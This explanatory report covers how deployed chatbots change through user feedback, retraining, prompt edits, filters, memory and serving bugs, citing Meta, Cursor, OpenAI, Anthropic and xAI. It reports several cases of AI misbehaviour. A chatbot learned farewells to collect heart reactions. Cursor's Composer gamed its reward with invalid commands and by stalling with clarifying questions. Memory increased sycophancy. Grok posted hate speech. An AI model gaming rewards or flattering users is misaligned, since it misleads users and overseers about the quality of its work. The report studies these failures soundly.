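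The aggressive version also began signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. P[Love] learned to predict hearts for farewells, so the chatbot trained on it learned to say goodbye. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The correlation of 0.95 did not reveal the problem because it came from earlier versions whose training did not reward exploiting farewells. Both versions trained on love also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

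### The dispute over feedback in ordinary replies

Users give hearts so rarely that researchers have looked for feedback in what users write anyway. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a public site where people try out different chatbots. In 223 usable conversations, they found 101 pieces of feedback, only nine of them positive. In 37 cases, the most common kind, the user repeated or rephrased a request. Other users corrected the chatbot, told it that it was wrong, or asked for something missing.

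The researchers then had a language model search the whole collection, which produced about 174,000 examples of feedback, with some 15 complaints for every piece of praise. In the conversations the researchers had read themselves, the model flagged 134 passages, of which 58 were correct, and missed 43 of the 101 real cases. Even so, after they trained three small models on the praised answers, a human judge preferred the trained versions to the originals in 69 to 81.5 percent of comparisons. The originals had no assistant training, so some of the improvement may have come simply from seeing how an assistant answers.

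Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) were less optimistic in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They found that requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users in the LMSYS collection praised a chatbot for going along with attempts to get around its safety rules. When they trained the model Vicuna to favour praised answers and avoid criticized ones, its score on a set of hard questions fell.

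Their main experiment tested whether the content of a complaint is useful, beyond the fact that somebody complained. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write two replacements for each answer that users had criticized. It wrote one from the user's original request alone and the other with the criticized answer and the user's complaint as well. A reward model then compared the two. It preferred the feedback-based answer 19 percent of the time when given only the original request, and 48 percent of the time, about the same as chance, when also given the complaint.

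Liu and colleagues then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations with each kind of replacement, using data from both LMSYS and WildChat. Using the complaints improved scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by people, and made no difference in the fourth. It lowered scores in all four comparisons on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users. With WildChat data, Mistral scored 31.8 on WildBench after training on the feedback-based answers and 51.7 after training on those written from scratch. The researchers suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely.

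The design has limits. GPT-4o-mini was much better than most of the chatbots in the logs, so it could often fix an answer without the user's complaint. The researchers acknowledge that they assumed each complaint was about the most recent answer and gave early and late complaints equal weight.

In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend replied in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the problem lay largely in how researchers had measured success. They began with 500 difficult requests and strong answers to them, and damaged each answer in four ways, for example by reversing a condition or leaving out a vital step. Because they knew what was wrong with each answer, they could generate a matching complaint. They also collected 1,000 cases of feedback from real conversations. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) revised the faulty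 answers in both sets with and without the complaint, and a third model checked whether each revision addressed the complaint.

On the real conversations, the complaint raised the share of successful fixes from 70 to 89 percent for the large model and from 26 to 53 percent for the small one. In the experiment with damaged answers, a complaint that explained the fix added about 9 percentage points for the large model and 32 for the small one, while a complaint that said only that the answer was wrong added 3 and 10. A thumbs-down gives a firm even less information, since the user may have disliked the tone.

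The researchers then gave pairs of revisions to an automatic judge, a language model that picks the better answer. They looked at cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, so the judge should have chosen it every time. On the real conversations, the judge chose it in 34 percent of cases for the large model and 54 percent for the small one. The judge appeared to favour better style over a corrected fact, and it did worse on errors that a similar model couldn't fix on its own. If so, tests that use such judges, including those of Liu and colleagues, may undervalue feedback most on hard questions.

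The reply has weaknesses of its own. The checker was given the user's complaint and the judge wasn't, so the checker assessed whether the revision did what this user wanted, which isn't always the same as whether it was the better answer. The checker was also unreliable on real conversations. Its agreement with human annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.81 for the damaged answers but only 0.24 for the real ones, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may have been the checker's. The results for damaged answers are more trustworthy. On those, the judge chose correctly in 55 percent of cases for the large model and 81 percent for the small one. The researchers only revised answers and didn't train any model on the results.

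They also concede that many complaints shouldn't change the answer for everyone who asks the same question, which narrows the disagreement. When they had a model decide which of the real complaints should, only 47.9 percent passed. Their example of one that shouldn't is a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. A firm could store that preference in the account's memory, but if it trained the shared model on the reply, other people asking for pasta might get vegan recipes too. The figures of 89 and 53 percent apply only to feedback that had passed this filter.

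So a complaint can help a model repair one answer and still make poor training material for all users. Jin and colleagues did train on such replies, and their results fit this. They rewrote criticized answers in WildChat with and without the user's reply in view, and trained small Llama models to prefer the rewrites to the originals. In a test where the judge knew a user's earlier conversations, the model trained on rewrites made with the reply won 52.0 percent of comparisons against ChatGPT's original answers, while the model trained on rewrites made without it won 46.3 percent. On two general benchmarks, the first model led by only about a point. Training improved the user-specific result by only 2.5 points when the researchers kept every rewrite, but by 23.4 when they used reward models to discard the poor ones.

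A firm can also skip the rewriting. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) show a model the user's next message and measure how this changes the probability of each word in the model's previous answer. In their example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and objects. When the model is shown the objection, the extra words become less probable, and training makes the model less likely to produce them next time. The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. Most scores rose slightly, although one model got worse at hard math and coding prompts. All four improved by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points on IFEval. These gains are small, but they can't come from a judge model's bias toward certain styles, because IFEval uses a program to check whether answers follow exact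 instructions.

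## Retraining and releasing a model on user data

Once a firm has a training signal, it still has to train, check and release a new version of the model. Firms rarely describe these steps in detail. One exception is *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's character chatbots. These are personas that users create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

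People use the characters mainly for entertainment and companionship, and Meta trained the model to increase engagement, meaning how often and how much people chatted. The maker of a general assistant has other goals, such as accuracy, so it might use the same steps to reward quite different answers.

### One training cycle at Meta

Meta tested seven versions internally before it opened the characters to the public on July 29, 2024. After that, each cycle began with users' conversations with the current version.

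Meta first removed unsafe conversations and ran automatic checks for details that could identify someone, to keep those details from annotators and out of the training data. Nie and colleagues don't report how many of these details the checks missed.

Far too many conversations remained to use them all. Meta used a small model to convert each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then discarded near-duplicates. It adjusted the sample so that its mix of languages, regions, purposes and conversation lengths matched either real traffic or targets set by staff. Meta also required at least a tenth of the sample to be opening exchanges, because first impressions affect whether people stay.

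At this stage, trained annotators rather than users judged the answers. They read the sampled user conversations and chose the more engaging of two possible answers to the latest message. They also rewrote poor answers and flagged needless refusals and stock phrases. In separate sessions, they held their own chats with the characters. Meta then dropped comparisons in which the two answers differed too much in length or number of emoji, so that the reward model wouldn't simply learn to favor longer answers or more emoji.

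Meta trained its main reward model on these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. Smaller models predicted what the user would do next, for example whether they would press thumbs-up or send another message within ten minutes. The version of the main reward model trained on data up to December 29, 2024 matched annotators' choices on 74.6 percent of comparisons from stored conversations and 65 percent of those from live sessions.

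Reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 23 matched the annotators' choice 72.5 percent of the time on stored conversations from September, but only 57.2 percent on those from October. On live sessions from October, it matched 50.3 percent of the time, which is about chance. Meta therefore needed new annotations in every cycle.

Meta then chose answers for the chatbot to imitate. For each sampled conversation, a model generated several answers to the user's latest message. The reward model scored them, and Meta kept the best one if its score was high enough. Researchers call this rejection sampling. Some of the answers came from a larger model, with 405 billion weights, that Meta never released in this product.

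Suppose a user tells a chatbot character that the president took office in 2025, not 2021. That message could enter the training set as a prompt. The chatbot would then learn from whichever reply scored as most engaging, so it would learn the right date only if that reply repeated it.

Meta used the selected answers to fine-tune Llama 3.1, its general model with 70 billion weights. It mixed in answers from internal chats, safety examples, examples of tool use such as image generation, and some of Llama's original training data to preserve general abilities. Nie and colleagues don't give the proportions, so readers can't tell how much of the mixture came from users.

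The mixture also included examples aimed at faults that staff had noticed in live traffic. For instance, some answers repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, and about 4 percent of answers contained "OMG". Changes to the data and training cut the rate of endless repetition by 57.8 percent and repeated phrases by 60 percent. Users helped with these repairs by running into the faults, whether or not they rated anything. After fine-tuning, Meta trained the model briefly on pairs of better and worse answers, mostly to fix urgent problems with safety and style.

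In the reinforcement learning stage, the model wrote several new answers to the same message, and training made the above-average ones more likely. If four answers score 1, 2, 2 and 3, the average is 2, so training favours the last answer and discourages the first. If all four score 2, the model learns nothing from them, so Meta looked for conversations where the scores varied widely. It had considered choosing conversations with the lowest average scores, but long conversations generally scored lower, and this method would have included four times too many role-play and romantic chats.

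Meta also tested whether the conversations needed to be recent. It trained the same starting model twice, once on conversations with the latest version and once on conversations with older versions. The recent conversations were close to on-policy data, meaning data produced by the same version of the model being trained. Users who got the model trained on recent conversations chatted 10.6 percent more by Meta's measure of depth, and its measure of breadth was 1.6 percent higher. This is good evidence that recent conversations were more useful than old ones. Meta didn't report how either model compared with one trained without any user conversations.

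Before release, Meta ran candidate models on standard tests and on conversations it had kept out of training. It checked for needless refusals, a preachy tone and bad formatting, and had people try to provoke unsafe answers. Finally, it ran an A/B test, usually giving the new version to a random 10 percent of traffic and the current version to another 10 percent. It compared the two groups over seven days.

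### Fifteen versions and one failure

Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which a user chatted during the test. If people in the comparison group chatted on an average of two days a week, an 8.8 percent increase would mean about 2.2 days. Engagement depth is the average amount of use, such as messages sent, among people who chatted at all. Depth can rise because light users have left, so it needs to be considered together with breadth.

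The table shows results for the eight versions that followed the public launch. Each engagement figure is the change from the version then in service, with an approximate 95 percent margin of error. The win rate is how often the reward model scored the new version's answer higher than the old version's, so 50 percent means no difference.

| Version and date | Breadth (percent) | Depth (percent) | Win rate, internal chats | Win rate, users' chats |
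|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, Aug 19, 2024 | −0.4 ± 1.3 | +3.5 ± 4.4 | 49.7 | 52.2 |
| 9, Sep 11 | +1.7 ± 1.0 | +1.4 ± 4.5 | 59.4 | 53.6 |
| 10, Sep 30 | +2.1 ± 1.2 | +3.8 ± 3.5 | 65.8 | 63.7 |
| 11, Oct 25 | +4.5 ± 1.0 | +18.2 ± 2.5 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| 12, Nov 25 | +0.1 ± 0.4 | −2.9 ± 2.7 | 43.7 | 70.7 |
| 13, Jan 5, 2025 | +2.1 ± 0.6 | +19.4 ± 2.3 | 57.3 | 58.8 |
| 14, Feb 14 | +8.8 ± 2.4 | +11.2 ± 3.9 | 57.3 | 68.1 |
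| 15, Mar 25 | +0.4 ± 0.5 | +5.0 ± 1.0 | 50.3 | 55.7 |

Nie and colleagues' main result is that seven of the eight versions had positive lifts, with gains of up to 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth, though not in the same version. They write in the introduction that all seven improved on both measures, but only six did, because breadth fell slightly for version 8. For four of those six (versions 10, 11, 13 and 14), both gains were larger than the margin of error.

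Some of the improvement came from new features. Version 9 let users request images, and a separate A/B test found that this feature raised breadth by 1.7 percent, about as much as the whole version did. In version 10 the characters began sending images unprompted, which the researchers call the main driver of engagement in that release. Much of the gain in breadth across both versions probably came from the images rather than from anything the model had learned from earlier chats.

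Version 12 went wrong because training optimized the reward model's score too strongly. A reward model is most reliable on answers similar to those the annotators compared. As training moves the chatbot's answers further from those, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse. Version 12 won 70.7 percent of the reward model's comparisons on users' chats but only 43.7 percent on internal ones, and depth fell by 2.9 percent. Nie and colleagues concluded that the model had overfitted, meaning it had adapted to peculiarities of the users' chats in its training data without improving in general.

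Meta then decided that a new version's win rate should stay below 65 percent, ideally around 60, and that a large gap between the two rates should count as a warning. The table supports the second rule more than the first. Versions 11 and 14 also exceeded 65 percent on users' chats, and both did well. Version 14 exceeded the limit after Meta had adopted it, although the researchers write that versions 13 to 15 respected it. The gap between the rates was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. But Meta had only one clear failure on which to base either rule.

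The focus on engagement probably made the model worse at other tasks. Version 7 scored 50.5 percent on a set of hard math problems and 66.6 percent on a programming test, while Meta's general model of the same size scored 68 and 86 percent. Math scores recovered somewhat in later versions, but the programming score fell to 55.8 percent in version 14. The model did get better at following a character's instructions. The share of answers that broke them fell from 26.6 percent in version 2 to 5.8 percent in version 8, according to an automatic judge. Annotators had marked such violations and rewritten the answers, so this improvement came at least partly from paid work.

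### Why Meta kept clicks out of reinforcement learning

Meta had enough traffic to train directly on predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. In a small study, both predictions largely matched the main reward model's judgments of which versions were better. But the researchers decided against using them as rewards in reinforcement learning because they found four ways a chatbot could exploit them.

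Users often gave a thumbs-up to a character's final answer but not to its clarifying questions, so the signal favoured long answers over useful questions. They also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when people exchange thanks and good wishes, so the signal rewarded flattery. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied with the type of chat. A model could therefore predict reactions well by recognizing the type, such as romantic role-play, regardless of the answer's quality. The predictions also depended too much on how happy the user was earlier in the conversation.

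The second problem had appeared in Meta's love-reaction study, where the chatbot learned to say goodbye. For the characters, Meta predicted whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but used these predictions only as extra scores when choosing answers to imitate. This is safer than reinforcement learning because it only chooses among a handful of answers that a model has already written. Reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring answers over many rounds, so any weakness in the score has more time to affect the chatbot.

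Users' chats still had some unwanted influence on the chatbot even with clicks kept out of the reward. In one experiment, Meta hid all emoji from the reward model so that it couldn't favour them. The average number of emoji per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversations. Meta responded by cleaning up the conversations before training on them.

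### Cursor's five-hour loop

Meta's public releases came 19 to 41 days apart. The code editor Cursor retrained its models on users' behaviour within hours, the fastest documented cycle of this kind. SpaceX has since bought Cursor and renamed it Grok Build (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, November 30, 2026). The figures below come from Cursor's own posts under the old name.

Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, has a simple decision to make. It can show a suggestion or stay silent. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the reward with 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

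0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25 percent, so training pushes Tab to make no suggestion when p is lower. The real reward also depends on the size of a suggestion, among other things. Cursor chose to change Tab itself instead of training a separate model to hide weak suggestions. A programmer found in 2022 that GitHub's Copilot used such a model.

This training method requires suggestions made by the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor had to release the new version and collect fresh reactions, which took 1.5 to 2 hours per round. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions.

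Composer, Cursor's larger coding model, does longer tasks, and each round of its loop took about five hours. Cursor collected billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from sessions with the current version, converted users' responses into rewards and adjusted the weights. It then ran the new version through automatic coding tests and released it if nothing had become significantly worse. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and responses arrived 10.3 percent faster. Jackson and colleagues don't report margins of error, the number of users or the length of the test, so it is hard to judge how reliable these small differences are.

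The same training also produced two cases of reward hacking. In the first, Composer issued invalid commands to avoid bad scores. In the second, it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not get a bad score for code it hadn't written and the reward did not penalize further questions. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

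Cursor argues that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in simulations, because real users object when a model doesn't do its job. That is true only to the extent that the reward reflects their objections. In the second case it didn't, and Cursor found the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code. A five-hour loop makes repairs faster, but it also means a bad incentive can change the model several times a day.

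Programming suits this kind of training better than conversation does. Users typically reacted within an hour, and a program can check whether an edit is still there. Even so, Cursor says it trains models like Composer mainly on simulated coding tasks. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a large set of these tasks, in environments that imitate real Cursor sessions. Live training corrects for what the simulations get wrong, especially the user's behaviour.

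*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Tencent's cloud division that records the code a programmer eventually leaves where the model made a suggestion. Another model trims that code to the length of a useful suggestion, and the original model is then trained to produce the trimmed code directly. Training therefore uses the content of the correction, whereas Tab's reward reflects only whether the user accepted or rejected the suggestion. Users' acceptance rate rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent, a large gain, though acceptance rates also depend on how many suggestions a tool offers and how long they are, as the results for Tab illustrate.

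Training data from a coding tool can also end up in a general model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that SpaceX trained Grok 4.5 "alongside Cursor", and Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* mentions added coding data from Cursor. Neither article shows that the data included customers' sessions, since Cursor also has its own simulated tasks.

### A router that learns while the main model doesn't

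A chatbot can improve through use even if the model that writes its answers learns nothing. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, consisted of a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a technical document published with the release, described the router as "continuously trained on real signals", including when users switched models, how often they preferred certain responses, and measured correctness.

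For example, a user might ask a difficult tax question, get a poor answer from the fast model, then switch to the reasoning model and ask again. If many people do this, the router can learn to send such questions to the reasoning model. The next user then gets a better answer, although the weights of both answering models haven't changed. But if both models give the wrong year for the president's inauguration, training the router won't correct the error.

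The statement about the router therefore applies only to that component. OpenAI may also have trained the answering models on users' chats, which its data policy allows, but the statement isn't evidence that it did. Fortune (2025) reported that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model, and many critics blamed the router for the new version's poor reception.

OpenAI later removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for people on its free and cheapest paid plans, in a change dated December 11, 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Subscribers to the more expensive plans kept the router. The brief news summary *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) reports that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1 percent to 7 percent, while the number of daily users fell. People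 apparently disliked waiting. If that account is right, users' behaviour changed ChatGPT by leading OpenAI's managers to switch off a component that was supposed to learn from users.

### Whether any chatbot learns continuously

As of early December 2026, no firm appears to have published evidence of a general chatbot whose weights change continuously as people use it. Among products with a documented method, Cursor came closest, but it also updated its Composer model in rounds. The weights stayed fixed between releases, so a programmer who corrected Composer would keep using the same model until the next version.

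The boldest claims are about Grok. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a post on a retailer's blog, describes an architecture that updates the model every week from real-world use. The post supports this mainly with Elon Musk's remark that major upgrades were arriving weekly. It dates the first public test version to February 17, 2026 and the second to March 3, two weeks later. Frequent releases could result from learning from users, but also from new instructions, bug fixes or training on other data.

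An earlier statement from xAI is similarly vague. After Grok posted antisemitic remarks in July 2025, the company said that millions of users on X let it "quickly identify and update the model where training could be improved", as CBS News reported. xAI didn't say there that it trained on users' messages, and users may only have alerted staff to a fault.

Systems that learn continuously are still a research goal. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build them. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls the loss of old abilities during new training "totally curable".

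The table lists the intervals that firms have documented, and two less certain ones. For comparison, Cursor wrote that most other providers release a new model only every few months.

| Product | What changes | Interval | What comes from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Weights of the suggestion model | 1.5 to 2 hours per round | Accepted and rejected suggestions |
| Cursor Composer | Weights of the coding model | As little as five hours | Responses to the model's edits and other actions |
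| Meta's character chatbots | Weights of the chat model | 19 to 41 days between public versions | Conversations, which annotators judge; predicted thumbs-up and continuation help select answers |
| GPT-5 router, August 2025 | The router, which chooses the answering model | "Continuously", with no number attached | Model switches and preferences |
| Grok 4.20 | Unclear | Two weeks between the first two test versions; weekly according to Basenor | Unclear |

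## Changes made without retraining

A firm can change a chatbot's answers the same day somebody complains, without waiting for a new model. It can edit the text sent with each question, block some answers, send questions to a different model, or fix the software that runs the model. Users often think these changes mean the chatbot has learned.

When a chatbot improves after users complain, they may be right that their complaints caused it. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for weeks that it had got worse, and a senior AI executive at AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to a default setting, a software bug and a line in the system prompt. The company had reversed or fixed all three by April 20, and it thanked the users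 who had sent in examples. User feedback led to the improvements, but engineers made them without having to change any model's weights.

### Edits to the system prompt

An edit to the system prompt reaches everyone who uses the product at once, and so does any mistake in it.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, somebody at xAI changed the prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on X, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The bot soon raised claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about unrelated topics such as business software. In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI said the edit was unauthorized and had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised stricter checks and a monitoring team, and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It had also blamed an unauthorized edit for an incident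 that February, according to The Decoder (2025).

Grok malfunctioned again in July, when an update to related code restored a set of old instructions. During the 16 hours the update was live, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. The company removed different instructions to find which ones caused the behavior, and blamed three: a description of Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and an instruction to keep its reply engaging. According to xAI, these made Grok echo earlier posts in the same thread, including hate speech.

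Users of X did influence those answers, but through posts that went into the model's input. In its detailed explanation, xAI mentioned only code and instructions. Observers could still easily have concluded that Grok had learned extremism from those users, especially since xAI's other statement that month was about updating the model where "training could be improved".

Outsiders couldn't fully check that explanation against the prompts xAI published. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about political correctness did not appear in the published prompts' history. xAI updated the public collection by hand, so it could differ from what Grok was using.

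Days later, xAI edited Grok's prompt to fix two more faults, which Willison (2025) recorded. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what xAI or Elon Musk had said. The surname answers drew on search results rather than text stored in the weights, though they are easy to mistake for learning because they repeated something people had written about Grok.

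Anthropic's archive of prompts for its Claude apps goes back to July 2024. For each current model, Anthropic publishes only the version of the core prompt that it uses in some chats with web search off. It doesn't publish the versions for other chats, including those with web search on. This is still more than most firms offered in July 2025, when Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed no system prompts for their leading systems.

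A prompt edit can also do damage that is hard to notice. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's prompt that limited final answers to 100 words, unless the task required more, and text between tool calls to 25 words. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. After users complained, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

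Opus 4.7 came out on the same day as that instruction, so a programmer who switched models and got worse code couldn't tell whether the weights or the prompt was responsible. The prompt for the Claude apps also changed with that release. One change, according to a summary on daily.dev, told Claude to prefer acting over asking clarifying questions. A user who had often complained about such questions might have thought the model had learned from those complaints.

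### Filters and limits on conversation length

A filter usually scores each message or answer on how likely it is to break a rule, and the product blocks anything above a threshold. If the operator lowers that threshold from 0.9 to 0.8, the product immediately starts blocking messages that score 0.85, some of them harmless. A filter can cover one app or all of a firm's traffic, depending on where the operator puts it.

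A firm can also retrain a filter on flagged conversations, as Anthropic's policy allows. The user then sees only that the product refuses requests it used to answer.

It can be hard to tell whether a filter exists. In July 2025, a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy would start printing its system prompt and then stop, as if something had cut it off. Willison first described this as a measure to protect the prompt, but later added that it might be a display fault, because the prompt contained formatting tags that the interface apparently failed to show.

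Limits on conversation length keep old text out of the model's input. Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023 and soon found that very long sessions could confuse the model. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a cap of five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the earlier conversation.

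Microsoft said it had set the limits based on feedback. Its data showed that most users found their answer within five turns, and that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. Five days later, it raised the limits to six turns per chat and 60 chats a day, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions*, and planned to raise the daily limit to 100. Microsoft had learned from its users, and Bing's answers could become less erratic as a result. But a cap only keeps users away from the conditions in which the model fails, and it also cuts short useful long conversations.

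Removing too much text also causes problems. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to discard the model's older reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. This was supposed to happen once, but a bug made it happen on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made earlier choices, so it repeated itself and seemed forgetful. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which helps explain why engineers took over a week to find it. They fixed it on April 10.

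### How ChatGPT and Claude remember an account

ChatGPT has stored notes in users' accounts since April 2024, when OpenAI introduced saved memories. During a chat, the model could send a short note to a tool called "bio", which stored it. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 of these notes in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. The notes came from 80 regular users who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it to researchers. Only 4 percent of the notes followed an explicit request to remember or forget something, so ChatGPT apparently saved the rest without being asked. The researchers looked for requests by searching for set words such as "remember" and "store", so they will have missed requests phrased in other ways.

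The study found that 84 percent of the notes were directly grounded in what the user had said. The other 16 percent may explain why a chatbot sometimes treats something the user never told it as fact.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming that draws on many past chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the 2026 version, which continually revises a broader summary of the user. For example, a note that someone is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that they went. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT followed users' preferences 71.3 percent of the time in 2026, up from 55.3 percent in 2025, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

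Claude's current memory is a set of short files, one for each topic, which users can read and edit. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that Claude adds to these files during a chat, so a new deadline can be available in the next conversation. An older version, still offered on Enterprise plans, updates a summary every 24 hours. Users on paid plans can also ask Claude to search their past chats, and the search appears in the conversation.

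Claude and ChatGPT both limit memory in ways that can make it look unreliable. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that each project has its own memory, so a correction in one project won't carry over to chats elsewhere. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive topics such as health or politics. In ChatGPT, choosing "Don't mention this again" reduces references to a piece of information without deleting its source.

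Because these notes stay with one account, a user can seem to have taught the model something. The user who corrected the inauguration date may get the answer 2025 next week, while a friend on another account still gets 2021, even though both accounts use the same weights.

OpenAI says that ChatGPT may also use details it remembers about a user to word a web search, so two people who ask the same question may get answers drawn from different pages. ChatGPT can list the chats, files or memories it used to personalize an answer, but the list may be incomplete.

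Stored information can also make a chatbot more agreeable. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested several models using two weeks of conversations from 38 people. Of the kinds of context they tried, memory profiles were associated with the largest increases in overly agreeable answers, including a rise of 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found an increase in all 14 models it tested, ranging from about 0.3 to 21 percentage points. Length alone didn't explain this, since adding 32,000 tokens of analytical conversation with no personal content lowered the rate of inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points on average. A user whose chatbot agrees with them more and more may believe the model has come to accept their view, even though it would give a less flattering answer to someone using another account.

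ChatGPT users can check for this without opening a second account. A temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized" doesn't use memories or custom instructions, which are standing directions the user writes. If ChatGPT no longer gives the right date there, the date probably came from a memory or a custom instruction.

Memory and training are separate, but both can use the same information. If a personal account has "Improve the model for everyone" turned on, OpenAI may train on remembered information as well as on chats. Turning off that setting doesn't turn off memory.

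### New settings, other models and rollbacks

A product can seem to gain or lose ability when its operator changes how long the model works on a problem. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. Some users had waited so long for answers that the program appeared frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks.

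Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it at medium, and on April 7 the company restored the higher default. Someone who saw only the results would have seen the tool get worse and then recover after complaints, much as it might have if Anthropic had retrained the model badly and then reversed the change.

Switching to another model works just as quickly. The operator can change the default for new chats or, as with GPT-5's router, choose a model for each question. The main risk is that users don't know which model produced an answer and credit one model with another's abilities. Developers can usually avoid this by requesting a particular version. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list the name to use for Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026. A new default in the Claude app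 doesn't by itself change which version a developer's program requests.

When a change goes wrong, the operator can often roll it back by returning to an earlier prompt, setting, piece of software or model. This is quick because the old version already exists and the operator doesn't need to fully explain the fault first. In September 2025, Anthropic rolled back part of the software behind Claude Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers could not reproduce the suspected problem in that model. When a ChatGPT update went wrong in April 2025, OpenAI edited the prompt and returned to an older model.

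A rollback removes useful changes along with harmful ones, and it does not fix a problem that those changes didn't cause. The old version may also have faults that people have forgotten. Grok's failure in July 2025 was in part an accidental rollback, because the instructions xAI blamed were ones it had already retired.

### Faults in the software that runs the model

A model with correct weights can still give poor answers, because other software sends each request to a server, runs the calculation and picks the words. In August and September 2025, three faults in this software lowered the quality of Claude's answers. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, Anthropic's report on the faults, is unusually specific about who noticed what.

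On August 5, about 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers, ones that Anthropic had set up for longer inputs. A routine change on August 29 in how the company distributed its traffic increased the share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on August 31. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next messages go there too, so two people using the same model on the same day could reasonably disagree about whether it had got worse. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), while on Amazon's cloud service the share of Sonnet 4 requests affected never exceeded 0.18 percent.

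From August 25, an incorrect setting on some of Anthropic's chips occasionally gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, as did errors in code.

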